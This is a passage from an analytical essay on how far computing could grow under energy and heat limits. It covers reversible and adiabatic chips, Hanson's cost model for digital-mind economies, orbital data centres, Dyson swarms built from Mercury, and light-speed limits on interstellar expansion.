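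Every step must therefore be able to run in both directions. IEEE's *Reversible Computing* defines a computation as reversible if each output could have come from only one input. An AND gate is not reversible because three different inputs give 0. The Toffoli gate, which is reversible, takes three bits, a, b and c, leaves a and b unchanged, and flips c if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, it ends up as a AND b, so the gate computes AND but keeps both inputs. Applying the gate a second time returns c to 0.

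Suppose a computer must check whether three bits are all 1. One Toffoli gate sets a blank scratch bit, which starts at 0, to 1 if the first two bits are both 1. A second gate combines the scratch bit with the third input and writes the answer into another blank bit. The computer then repeats the first gate, which returns the scratch bit to 0 so it can be reused. This takes three gates, where a conventional circuit needs two. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that gates of this kind can run any program an ordinary computer can, as American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (2017) recounts.

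Bennett's first method takes twice as many steps as the original program and needs room for a record of each one. In 1989 he showed how to save most of that memory by taking more steps. For example, the computer could split a million-step program into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 steps. It would run each block, copy the result, and run the block backwards to clear its records before starting the next. It would never hold more than about 2,000 records and results. At the end, it would go through the blocks again to clear the results, so the whole program would take four million steps.

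### How slow switching saves energy

A chip stores a 1 by charging a wire and the transistors attached to it. In an ordinary circuit, the charge flows from a supply at the full voltage, V. If the capacitance is C, resistance turns ½CV² of energy into heat. When the bit returns to 0, the circuit releases the stored energy, another ½CV², as heat. Running the chip more slowly does not reduce either loss.

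An adiabatic circuit raises the supply voltage gradually, so that the voltage on the wire can keep up with it. If charging takes a time T, the current is CV/T. A current I flowing through a resistance R releases I²R of heat each second, so the total heat is:

(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

In a reversible circuit, the power supply raises its voltage gradually to charge a wire, then lowers it just as gradually so that the charge flows back into the supply for the next operation. Doubling the time each change takes halves the heat. A wire charging by itself would take roughly RC, its resistance multiplied by its capacitance. If the circuit takes 100 times as long as that, it loses only 2% as much energy as an ordinary circuit.

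Hannah Earley, who co-founded the London company Vaire Computing in 2021 to build reversible computers, worked out the relation between their heat and speed in 2022. In an example she gave to von Hippel (2025), in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, halving a reversible chip's clock speed cuts its power to a quarter, because it does half as many operations and each releases half as much heat. Two such chips can therefore do the work of one fast chip using half the power.

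*RENESIS* (Thornton 2026) gives a practical reason why adiabatic circuits need reversible logic. Charge can return to the supply only if the circuit opens a path for it, and the right path depends on the value of the bit. A gate that has lost this information has to dump the charge, releasing the full CV², which in present chips is about a million times the Landauer limit. Reversible logic can therefore save energy long before chips approach that limit.

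### The cheapest speed

Hanson calculated how fast the owner of reversible computers should run them. Suppose N processors run at speed s. Their output is V = Ns. Owning and housing each processor costs p. Each one does s operations per second, and the heat per operation is proportional to s, so energy and cooling cost qs² per processor, where q is a constant. The total cost is:

C = pN + qNs²

Dividing by the output gives the cost of each unit of computing:

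C/V = p/s + qs

Running the hardware faster spreads its cost over more work but raises the cost of energy and cooling for each unit of computing. The total cost per unit is lowest when p = qs². At that speed, the hardware costs as much as the energy and cooling combined, and the total is 2√(pq) per unit.

This is why Hanson expects pipes to fill about half the volume of an em city. He assumes engineers will find compact ways to supply energy, so most of the second half of the budget goes to moving heat. But equal spending doesn't necessarily mean equal volume, so his estimate of the pipes' volume is much less certain than his result about costs.

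The formula also implies that if reversible processors fell to a quarter of their price, owners would run them at half the speed and computing would cost half as much. With conventional chips, cheaper hardware doesn't reduce the energy per operation, so the electricity bill sets a minimum cost.

Present prices give little reason to run reversible chips slowly. An AI data centre costs around $45,000 per kilowatt to build, and supplying a kilowatt for five years at five cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $2,200. Even if a quarter of the construction cost goes on cooling and power equipment, the computers cost about two and a half times as much as that equipment and the electricity combined. Under Hanson's rule, the owner of reversible chips with these costs should run them about 1.6 times faster. Slow reversible chips will make commercial sense only if hardware becomes much cheaper or power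 much more expensive.

### Growth under a heat limit

If governments capped the heat the economy could release, power would become more expensive because companies would bid for the right to release heat. Once the economy reached the cap, total output would stop growing with conventional chips, while reversible chips would let output keep growing, but only slowly.

If each processor releases hs² of heat, where h is a constant, N processors release H = hNs². Holding H fixed and solving for the speed gives s = √(H/hN). Total output is then:

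Ns = √(NH/h)

Total output grows only as the square root of the number of machines. Quadrupling the machines halves the speed of each one and doubles total output. The table extends this to larger numbers and shows how long the growth would take if factories doubled the number of machines every month.

| Hardware | Speed of each machine | Total output | Time at one hardware doubling a month |
|---|---|---|---|
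| 1 | 1 | 1 | start |
| 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 months |
| 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 4 months |
| 1,024 | 1/32 | 32 | 10 months |
| about 1 million | about 1/1,000 | about 1,000 | 20 months |

Each doubling of output now takes two doublings of hardware, so the economy takes twice as long to double. It also needs far more material. A petawatt of today's AI processors would contain about 2 million tonnes of silicon, and a million times as much would cover all the land on Earth to a depth of about six millimetres. These figures leave out the circuit boards, racks and wiring around the processors, which weigh much more.

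If each mind keeps the same amount of hardware, quadrupling the machines gives four times as many minds, each thinking at half speed. An em that ran at 1,000 times human speed before the economy reached the cap would run at human speed in the last row of the table. Employers who needed quick answers could spread one mind over more machines, because much of what a brain does happens in parallel. Using twice the hardware per mind would give twice the original number of minds at the original speed, with the same total output.

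Reversible circuits would be slower, but still fast enough to run detailed brain models in real time. These models update each neuron about once a millisecond. An H100 runs at 1.83 billion cycles a second, and at a thousandth of that speed it would still complete about 1,800 cycles in that interval. Communication between machines would be the harder problem, because each mind would occupy more of them. Slower chips release less heat, so they can sit closer together, which would shorten some of the distances that signals have to travel.

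### What limits the savings

#### Leakage

A slower operation gives transistors more time to leak current, so below a certain speed the total energy per operation starts to rise again.

If each processor leaks a constant ℓ watts, the total heat becomes H = N(hs² + ℓ). For a fixed H, output is highest when leakage makes up half the heat, at N = H/(2ℓ) processors. Adding more would reduce total output, because their leakage would leave too little of the heat budget for computing. The square-root rule therefore has a limit, and only transistors that leak less can raise it.

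#### Information that the computer still has to erase

A digital mind that runs for years cannot keep all its information or reverse all its computation. It takes in new information, forgets old information, and overwrites its own state as it thinks.

Suppose it takes 100 bits to describe the state of each of a brain's 10¹¹ neurons, and a reversible computer replaces these descriptions once a second. It would erase 10¹³ bits a second. A conventional computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, with ten erasures for each, would erase 1,000 times as many. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023), Michael Frank and Alexander Edwards projected that a typical signal in a conventional circuit would carry at least 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules). If erasing a bit takes that much energy, 10¹³ erasures a second would release 2 milliwatts of heat, about a hundredth of the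 power the same mind would use on the best possible conventional chips.

Input and output would add very little heat. Discarding a billion bits of sensory data a second would release 0.2 microwatts at the same energy per bit, though sending the data over long wires would take more power.

Error correction also has to erase bits. A computer cannot reverse the random noise that causes errors, so it has to erase its record of each error. If one operation in a million went wrong and each error took about 20 bits to record, a mind doing 10¹⁵ operations a second would release only about 4 microwatts of heat this way. But errors from heat and radiation build up over time, so a machine running 1,000 times more slowly would have about 1,000 times as many of them per operation. Error correction would therefore matter more as the economy added slower machines.

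#### Extra circuits and power clocks

Reversible circuits are also larger. Most adiabatic designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, one for the bit and one for its opposite, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Gates also have to work in step with the rising and falling supply, so some are needed only to hold signals until the next part of the circuit is ready. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) presents a circuit for comparing two 4-bit numbers in which half of the 22 gates serve only this purpose.

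The power supply, known as a power clock, has to take back the charge and deliver it again in the next cycle. Engineers use a resonator for this, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth as in a pendulum. If the resonator loses 1% of the energy in each cycle, the chip cannot cut its energy use by more than a factor of 100, however slowly the gates switch.

Because of these drawbacks, Thornton doubts that adiabatic circuits will replace general-purpose processors. He expects adiabatic circuits to suit repetitive work that keeps the hardware busy, while conventional circuits control them. The arithmetic inside AI models fits that description well. Engineers have mostly designed adiabatic circuits by hand, but Thornton's design program, RENESIS, converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and searches for versions that use less energy.

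### How much could reversible chips save?

Frank and Edwards used the chip industry's roadmap to estimate what adiabatic switching could achieve with future transistors. They compared adiabatic and conventional circuits at a range of voltages and levels of heat. For the same heat, adiabatic circuits did up to about 100 times as much switching as conventional ones (6.6 doublings) when each ran at its own best voltage, and up to about 400 times as much (8.6 doublings) when both ran at the same low voltage.

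The estimate is preliminary. It leaves out some kinds of leakage and all the extra gates and steps that reversible logic requires. If those extra gates and steps quadrupled the switching needed for each useful result, they would cancel two of the doublings. The 400-fold figure also assumes that thermal noise does not cause too many errors at very low voltage.

Reversible computing brings the largest gains when each square centimetre of chip releases about 0.01 watts of heat. An H100 releases nearly 90 watts per square centimetre, so reversible chips would need almost 9,000 times as much area to release the same heat. Reversible chips drawing a petawatt would contain about 19 billion tonnes of silicon, compared with 2 million tonnes for H100s drawing the same power.

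Frank and Edwards expect conventional circuits to improve only another 2- to 12-fold before progress ends in the early to mid-2030s. The ceiling that Ho and colleagues calculated is much higher, at about 340 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's Vera Rubin, or 8.4 doublings. Part of the difference is that Frank and Edwards count only the energy of the circuits. Their history of supercomputers shows that better processor and system design contributed as much as better circuits to a 40,000-fold gain between 1997 and 2022. If conventional circuits stall that early, reversible computing would become attractive sooner, but the total room for improvement would be smaller than those 8.4 doublings plus another eight.

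### Test chips

A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built prototype adiabatic chips in the 1990s, and Frank joined it as a doctoral student in 1995. Funding then dwindled because ordinary chips were improving quickly. Frank left the field for a while before starting a new research group at Sandia.

The Sandia group finished designing a test chip in August 2020. The group also simulated simple memory circuits based on much older manufacturing methods, and found losses as low as about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per transistor, around 700 times the Landauer limit. Frank's resonator, which he patented in 2023, lost very little energy in simulations, but the simulations used a simple stand-in for the circuits it would have to drive.

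Frank joined Vaire in 2024. The company's first test chip, Ice River, puts a resonator and reversible logic on the same piece of silicon. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that in an August 2025 test the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that a conventional driver would have used 1.77 times as much energy as the resonator to charge a bank of capacitors on the chip, and 1.41 times as much to run a circuit that adds numbers, which matches the 30% saving.

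Both results fell short of the factor of two that Vaire had expected from simulations. Kahn (2025) reported Vaire's claim that its technology could halve the electricity needed for many computations. In *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, Earley told Clarke that the team had put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic simple, and that it aimed to make a second chip that could compete with conventional ones on performance, power and area.

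That has not happened yet. In April 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. Vaire's news list, whose latest item is from September 2026, includes no results from a second chip. In 2025 the company planned to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028.

Vaire's long-term target is much higher. Boing Boing (2025) quotes Earley as hoping for a 4,000-fold improvement over 10 to 15 years, using a tiny mechanical resonator that Vaire expects to recover 99.97% of the energy. Going from a 1.41-fold to a 4,000-fold improvement would take 11.5 doublings, or one every 10 to 16 months. Even before 2000, conventional chips took longer than that to double their efficiency, about 18 months.

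Ice River also used a 22-nanometre manufacturing process, which is several generations old, so its 30% energy saving does not make it competitive with a modern chip. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's newest chip technology is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one it announced in 2021. That is a larger gain than Ice River's adder achieved, and it was made without reversible logic. But a 1.7-fold gain is slow for conventional chips. If efficiency had doubled every 2.7 years, it would have risen about 3.6-fold in those five years.

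Simulations of more modern adiabatic circuits suggest moderate savings. Łukowski and colleagues found that their adiabatic circuits, in a 16-nanometre process, used up to about five times less energy than conventional circuits at reduced speeds. Slowing them further did not help much, because the circuits dumped charge trapped in their gates every cycle. Fully reversible designs like those from Sandia are meant to eliminate such losses, but they require more complicated circuits.

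#### Superconducting circuits

Superconducting circuits have no electrical resistance to steady currents and can switch with very little energy. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the minimum energy physics permits to flip, about a million times less than today's chips use.

It works only at −269 °C, about 4 degrees above absolute zero. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so it is about 70 times lower there than at room temperature. But even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from the cold circuits to a warm room, which cancels the advantage. Large helium refrigerators need several hundred joules, so the million-fold saving would shrink to a few thousand-fold. That would still be a large improvement if engineers could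 build whole processors this way. When the heat from refrigeration is included, cold circuits on Earth can release less heat than the room-temperature Landauer limit only if they are also reversible.

### Hanson's date of 2035

In 2013 Hanson forecast that the energy used per gate operation would fall to the Landauer limit around 2035, and that computers could then improve further only by becoming reversible. The 2035 date now looks decades too early.

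A year later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, interviewed the Sandia engineer Erik DeBenedictis. In the interview, *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), he estimated that a logic operation used about 50,000 kT, including the energy lost in wires. That is 72,000 times the Landauer limit. To reach the limit by 2035, chips would have had to halve their energy per operation every 16 months. DeBenedictis expected them to use about 2,000 kT per operation in 2030, still nearly 3,000 times the limit, and did not expect reversible computing to be in wide use by then.

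Even that was probably too optimistic. Frank and Edwards put the conventional minimum at 0.2 femtojoules, about 70,000 times the Landauer limit, and expect the industry to reach that minimum around 2030. If energy per operation kept halving every 2.7 years after that, chips would reach the Landauer limit in the 2070s, but conventional circuits would become unreliable long before then.

Chipmakers could still have a reason to adopt reversible computing around 2035. If conventional circuits stop improving in the early to mid-2030s, as Frank and Edwards expect, recovering energy would be one of the few ways left to make circuits more efficient, even though their energy use would still be far above the Landauer limit. Vaire expects all computation to be reversible in 15 years, but its published measurements so far cover only capacitors and an adder. So companies would have to develop the technology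 much faster than they have been to make it common by Hanson's date.

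## What would moving into space change?

An economy at the Earth's heat limit could also keep growing by putting its new computers in space. The Sun gives off 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, and the Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of it. World power use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's whole output, which is 31 more doublings than it would take to match the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Shulman gave nearly the same ratio when he told 80,000 Hours that the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth. Using all of it would raise his figure of 50,000 brain-equivalents per living person to about 50 trillion.

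Those 31 doublings would take 2.6 years at one a month, 44 years at one every 17 months (Binder's figure with today's solar panels), and 465 years at the world economy's recent pace. In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by whether they used the energy of a planet, a star or a galaxy. He calculated that humanity would reach the second level, the energy of a star, in 3,200 years if it grew 1% a year. Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation puts it at about 200 years with growth of 15% a year.

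### Losing heat in a vacuum

A computer in orbit has no air or water around it, so it can lose heat only by radiating it. Each square metre of a surface at absolute temperature T radiates εσT⁴ watts, where σ is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant used in the Earth's heat balance and ε, the emissivity, is the fraction of a perfect radiator's output that the surface emits. Good coatings have an emissivity of about 0.9. At 300 K, a flat radiator with such a coating sheds about 410 watts per square metre from each side. Both sides together shed roughly 800 watts after subtracting the small amount of heat absorbed from the Earth and Sun.

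A 1-gigawatt data centre would need about 1.2 square kilometres of radiator. It would also need about 3 square kilometres of solar panels, since sunlight in space delivers 1,361 watts per square metre and panels turn perhaps 25% of that into electricity. The radiators add weight, but they cover less area than the solar panels that any orbital computer needs anyway.

Hotter radiators can be much smaller, because doubling the absolute temperature multiplies the heat radiated per square metre by 16. The table assumes an emissivity of 0.9 and ignores heat absorbed from the surroundings.

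| Radiator temperature | Heat shed per square metre, both sides | Area for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W | 1.2 km² |
| 350 K (77 °C) | 1,530 W | 0.65 km² |
| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,610 W | 0.38 km² |
| 600 K (327 °C) | 13,200 W | 0.08 km² |

Ordinary chips cannot run at the temperatures in the lower rows. A heat pump could keep them cool while the radiator ran hot, but raising the heat from 350 K to 500 K would take at least 0.43 joules of work for each joule removed. The radiator would shrink from 0.65 to 0.22 square kilometres, while the panels would grow from 2.9 to 4.2 square kilometres to power the pump. That saves weight only if a square metre of radiator weighs at least about three times as much as a square metre of panel.

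Engineers could instead mount the chips on the backs of the solar panels, which would then radiate the heat. At about Earth's distance from the Sun, a panel that absorbs 90% of the light and turns all of it into heat settles at about 330 K, or 58 °C. Chips can work at that temperature, although the solar cells lose some efficiency. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes a satellite of this kind to save weight.

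Very cold radiators could save energy. At the Landauer limit, a computer at 30 K could erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300 K. On Earth, the energy needed for refrigeration cancels this gain. Far from the Sun, a well-shaded radiator can reach 30 K without a refrigerator, but it needs 10,000 times as much area per watt as a radiator at 300 K. Like reversible computing, this approach would use more material to save energy, which suits an economy where material is plentiful and energy is scarce.

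### Sending results instead of power

Shulman expects computing to move off the planet because of heat, since chips have little need to be on Earth. Digital researchers in orbit could design a drug and send down only the design, in a signal that carries almost no energy. A laser link that NASA tested in 2023 sent 200 gigabits a second from orbit to the ground. If each digital mind sent a million bits a second, that link could serve 200,000 of them. At 400 watts each, they would release 80 megawatts of heat in space. A receiving station that drew a kilowatt would release 1/80,000 as much on Earth.

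All the power beamed down from space would end up as heat on the Earth, along with whatever the receiver wastes. Nachtrieb and Smith describe solar collectors around the Sun that would send power to planets by laser or microwave, but the Earth could accept only a tiny fraction of it. So people on Earth could have as much software, research and entertainment as computers in space could produce, but making their physical goods would still have to fit within the planet's heat budget, unless factories in space made those too.

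Computers in low orbit would also heat the Earth. At an altitude of 650 kilometres, the planet fills almost a third of the sky, and a flat panel that faces the Sun above the line between day and night sends about a quarter of its heat towards the ground. The panel absorbs 3.6 watts of sunlight for every watt of electricity it produces, so the Earth receives nearly 0.9 watts of extra heat per watt of electricity, about as much as from a panel on bare soil. This would not matter for a few terawatts, but a petawatt of computers would have to orbit much higher. At 36,000 kilometres, less than 0.1% of the heat from the same panel reaches the Earth.

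### Orbital computing in late 2026

Orbital computing so far consists of single test satellites and large plans. The start-up Starcloud launched an NVIDIA H100 in November 2025. The Next Web reports that the chip had 100 times the computing power of anything flown before, and that in December Starcloud used it to run a language model and, for the first time in orbit, to train one. The company planned a 200-kilowatt satellite for October 2026. It raised $250 million in August, but Dina (2026), in *Starcloud raised $250mn for orbital AI data centres*, expects it to have trouble booking launches after SpaceX retires its Falcon 9 rocket in 2028.

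The most detailed study comes from Google's Project Suncatcher. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) proposes clusters of satellites carrying Google's AI chips. The satellites would orbit along the line between day and night, where sunlight is almost constant and a solar panel can collect up to eight times as much energy a year as one at mid-latitudes on the ground.

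The example cluster has 81 satellites within a radius of one kilometre, with neighbours 100 to 200 metres apart. They have to fly this close because the laser beams that link them spread out, so the light reaching a receiver falls with the square of the distance. Today's links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, and Google wants about 10,000. A laboratory version sent 800 gigabits a second each way. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes avoiding formation flying by stringing the computers along a tether, with 2 to 20 megawatts per chain.

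Google also fired protons at one of its chips to imitate radiation in orbit. A well-shielded chip would receive about 750 rads over five years there. The chip's memory began to malfunction at 2,000 rads, and no chip failed permanently at doses up to 15,000. The radiation did cause silent errors, at a rate that implies about nine a year for each chip in orbit. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think this is probably acceptable for answering queries but are less sure about training, where an unnoticed error could spoil later work. They leave cooling and repair for future research. A satellite would have to carry spare chips, since no technician would be there to replace broken ones.

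#### What launches cost

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the current launch price at $3,600 per kilogram. At that price, launching a satellite that weighs about 20 kilograms per kilowatt of power, like SpaceX's recent Starlink models, would cost $14,700 per kilowatt for each year of service. At $200 per kilogram, it would cost $810 per kilowatt a year, within the $570 to $3,000 that US data centres pay for electricity.

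Google's study estimates that launch prices could fall to $200 per kilogram by about 2035, because SpaceX's price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass launched. The study's curve starts at $1,800 per kilogram, when SpaceX had launched about 400 tonnes, but the price has not followed the curve since. SpaceX says it has launched about 7,400 tonnes since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). That is over four more doublings, so the curve predicts about $700 per kilogram, a fifth of the price the study uses for today. SpaceX may be keeping the difference as profit, since some estimates put its margins as high as 75%. The forecast also requires about 1,800 Starship flights.

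Even if launches were free, moving into space would save little compared with the cost of building a data centre. At five cents per kilowatt-hour, a kilowatt of electricity costs about $440 a year, or about 1% of the cost of building a kilowatt of AI data centre capacity. Satellites would avoid that bill but need nearly all the same chips, plus radiators and spares. Speed is the better commercial argument, because satellite operators would not have to wait for a grid connection or a gas turbine.

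Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* estimates that launching 1,000 AI chips on a Falcon 9 costs about $74,000 per chip, roughly twice the price of an H100. At SpaceX's target of $100 per kilogram for Starship, the launch cost would fall to $1,600 per chip, not counting the panels and radiators.

#### SpaceX's million satellites

SpaceX has by far the largest plan. In January 2026 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses satellites, to approve up to a million orbital data centres. SpaceX called them a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (quoted in FCC, 2026). The FCC approved the system, named Starmind, on November 25. SpaceX has until 2033 to launch one satellite, until 2038 to launch half and until 2040 to finish, according to *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (Neenan, 2026). Each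 satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across, according to *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026).

The hardware is further along than those deadlines suggest. NVIDIA worked with SpaceX to redesign its Vera Rubin computers for space (Jewett 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). The new design fits 72 AI processors into a third of their usual space, and the companies plan to launch it in 2027 (Udinmwen 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*).

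Launch capacity is much further behind. SpaceX wants to add 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year, which it says will take thousands of launches annually. *Starmind* (Canales, 2026) counts about 145 Starship launches a year that regulators have approved or cleared, and notes that the rocket has reached orbit only twice. If each launch carried 200 tonnes of satellites as light for their power as Starlink's, 145 launches would add about 1.4 gigawatts a year. Data centres on the ground added about 8 gigawatts in 2025.

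Canales compared four independent cost models, which put orbital computing at about 1.5 to more than 3 times the cost of computing on the ground, and he expects a pilot fleet at most. He used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that opposed the licence, but SpaceX has itself warned investors that the business may never be commercially viable. These are strong reasons for doubt about the next decade, but they matter much less for an economy that has run out of room on Earth, because a threefold difference in cost is only about 1.6 doublings.

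### Starting an industry off the Earth

Launching everything from the ground would stop working long before computers used the Sun's whole output. At 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a petawatt of satellites would weigh about 20 billion tonnes, or 100 million Starship loads. A large methane rocket burns roughly 300 megajoules of fuel for each kilogram it puts into orbit, so a satellite would have to run for about ten weeks to generate as much energy as its launch used. Even if all the satellites' energy went into launching more of them, the power supply could double no faster than about every seven weeks, however cheap the panels became.

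The rockets would also heat the planet. If an economy launched that petawatt of satellites within one month, burning the fuel would release heat at an average of about 2.3 PW, more than the steady 2 PW that would eventually warm the Earth by 3 K. Satellites ten times lighter would reduce this to about 0.2 PW, but a little over three more doublings would cancel the reduction. To keep doubling, the industry would have to make most of its equipment in space.

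The Moon is the nearest source of material. Escaping its gravity takes 2.8 megajoules per kilogram, compared with 63 for the Earth's, and with no air to slow the material down, an electric catapult could launch it. Lunar rocks contain plenty of silicon, aluminium, iron and oxygen but very little carbon or hydrogen. Panels, frames and radiators could be made from lunar material, but advanced chips could not at first, because they depend on long supply chains.

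Chips are light, so an economy could launch them from Earth and make the heavy parts in space. The silicon in a petawatt of processors would fill only about 10,000 Starships, although circuit boards and memory would multiply that several times.

If off-Earth factories make 99% of their own mass and import the rest, each tonne launched supports 100 tonnes of industry. That allows 6.6 more doublings than launching everything from Earth, after which growth again depends on how fast Earth can launch the remaining 1%. Only an industry that makes every part it needs can keep doubling without launches from Earth. Nobody has yet built a factory on the Moon.

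Starting small adds little time if the copying works. An industry that began with 1 gigawatt would need 58 doublings to use the Sun's whole output, 14 more than one that began with today's world power use. Those extra doublings would take 14 months at one doubling a month, or about 20 years at 17 months per doubling.

### Taking Mercury apart

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that an advanced civilization might surround its star with solar collectors. A solid shell would be unstable, so later designs use a Dyson swarm, a very large number of separate collectors in orbit. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg described how to build one in *Eternity in six hours* (2013), a paper mainly about how far a civilization could spread through the universe.

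The material for the solar collectors would come from dismantling Mercury, which is rich in metal, has weak gravity and receives 6.7 times as much sunlight per square metre as the Earth. The first collectors would power machines that mine the planet. Electric launchers would throw the mined material into orbit, where factories would turn it into more collectors, and these would send power back to the mines.

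Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that dismantling Mercury to build solar collectors would take 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. They assume that the project starts with one square kilometre of collectors, which turn a third of the sunlight into useful power. A tenth of this power would lift material off the planet, and the rest would go to mining and processing or be wasted. They also assume that half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors, and that each load takes five years to become working collectors in the right orbit.

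The finished swarm is about 55 doublings larger than the first square kilometre, so the collectors double every seven or eight months on average. The five-year processing delay sets this pace. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, comes to 3.9 kilograms per square metre. On Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a collector of that weight collects as much energy as it took to make in under three days. Even if making it took ten times as much energy, the doubling time would rise only to about 13 months. If processing took one year instead of five, the doubling time would fall to between two and three months.

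A payback of three days looks ambitious but not absurd beside Binder's 4.3 days for a system with batteries in much weaker sunlight. The larger assumption is that machines could run mines, launchers and factories near the Sun for decades and build all their own replacements. An industry on the Moon would also have to be completely self-sufficient.

#### The heat of dismantling a planet

Waste heat would limit how fast Mercury could be dismantled. Pulling the planet apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules. Suppose the launchers are 90% efficient and waste heat equal to a tenth of that energy warms the ground. To radiate this heat away over four years, the surface would have to reach about 4,300 K, which is hot enough to boil rock. At 1,000 K, shedding the same heat would take more than 1,300 years.

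The launchers could send some of the heat away with the cargo. Rock that left the planet about 700 K hotter than it started would carry off all the waste heat in this example. But Armstrong and Sandberg allow nine times as much energy for mining, processing and losses as for lifting. The project would have to use nearly all of that energy in orbit, where radiators can spread out. The swarm could still be possible, but 31 years looks much too short unless almost no heat stays on the planet.

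#### Where the computers would go

The collectors provide only power, so a digital-mind economy would also need somewhere to put its computers. Chips mounted on panels at Mercury's distance from the Sun would settle at about 260 °C, too hot for ordinary silicon. At the Earth's distance they would stay near 58 °C, but the swarm would have to cover 6.7 times the area to collect the same power. Spread over that area, half of Mercury's mass would provide about 0.6 kilograms per square metre for panel, chip and radiator together. That is thin, but still several times heavier per square metre than Binder's plastic film.

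A large swarm would also warm the Earth, even if it left a gap for sunlight to reach the planet. The collectors would eventually emit all the energy they absorb as infrared, and some of that would hit the Earth. A swarm inside the Earth's orbit that captured 1% of the Sun's output and radiated evenly in all directions would add about 3.4 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe, causing roughly 2.6 K of warming with climate feedbacks included. The swarm could cancel this warming by blocking about 1.4% of the Earth's sunlight.

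Shading the Earth would not offset the heat from a complete swarm, which would send it 340 watts per square metre of infrared, more than the 238 it now absorbs from the Sun. The builders would have to aim their radiators away from the plane of the Earth's orbit. Unless someone planned for this, the Earth's heat limit could return about 37 doublings from now.

### How far apart can minds work together?

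A Dyson swarm at the Earth's distance from the Sun would be 300 million kilometres across. Nothing travels faster than light, so minds on opposite sides would wait more than half an hour for each other's replies.

| One-way distance | Light delay | Delay to a mind running 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Across a Suncatcher cluster, 2 km | 7 microseconds | 7 milliseconds |
| Ground to a satellite overhead, 650 km | 2 milliseconds | 2 seconds |
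| Earth to Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Earth to Sun | 8.3 minutes | 5.8 days |
| Across the Earth's orbit | 17 minutes | 11.5 days |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years |

Fast minds who worked together would therefore still crowd into small clusters, as in Hanson's em cities, and would wait a long time for replies from other clusters, as people do with letters. That would suit work that divides into large independent pieces, such as searching for proofs or testing designs. A market or government that spanned the swarm would seem very slow to its members. An eight-minute delay would matter little to minds running at human speed, so an economy that used slow, energy-saving hardware could also spread out more easily.

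A digital mind could avoid waiting by sending a copy of itself. A copy with 64 bits for each of 10¹⁵ connections would take almost four days to send over a link like NASA's, or less than two hours at the 10 terabits a second that Google wants between its satellites. The copy could then converse locally, but its memories would diverge from the original's.

### Beyond the Sun

Once an economy used all the Sun's light, it could get more only by reaching other stars. If stars are spread evenly and the settled region is a sphere, the economy's power would be proportional to the cube of the sphere's radius. The radius cannot grow faster than the speed of light, so the power cannot grow faster than the cube of time.

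Growth at a continuous rate r requires the radius to increase by r/3 of its length each year. Setting this equal to the speed of light gives the largest sphere within which exponential growth is possible:

X = 3c/r

The radius is 300 light-years at 1% annual growth, but only 20 light-years at 15%. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that at 15% growth, energy demand would reach this limit in about 237 years, at roughly the output of 130 Suns. They also write that expanding to the whole Galaxy would allow a few centuries of growth, but by their own formula, 15% growth would end long before the economy had settled even a millionth of the Galaxy.

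If resources were spread evenly through space, an economy expanding in every direction at the speed of light could keep doubling every month only until it reached a radius of about 0.36 light-years. That is less than a tenth of the way to the nearest star, so the economy would use up the Sun's resources and then have to wait for those of other stars. A ship travelling at the speed of light would take 4.2 years to reach the nearest one, long enough for about 51 more doublings at the earlier pace.

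Once a civilization is expanding among the stars, each doubling of its power requires the radius of the region it occupies to grow by 26%. A civilization that had expanded at nearly the speed of light for 100 years would need another 26 years to double its power, and one that had expanded for 1,000 years would need another 260. Growth would slow further once the region was wider than the Galaxy's disc is thick, about 1,000 light-years, because expanding above and below the disc would add few new stars. The Galaxy's total starlight is about 35 doublings above the Sun's output. At one doubling a month, power would reach that level in three years, but light takes about 75,000 years to travel from here to the far side of the Galaxy.
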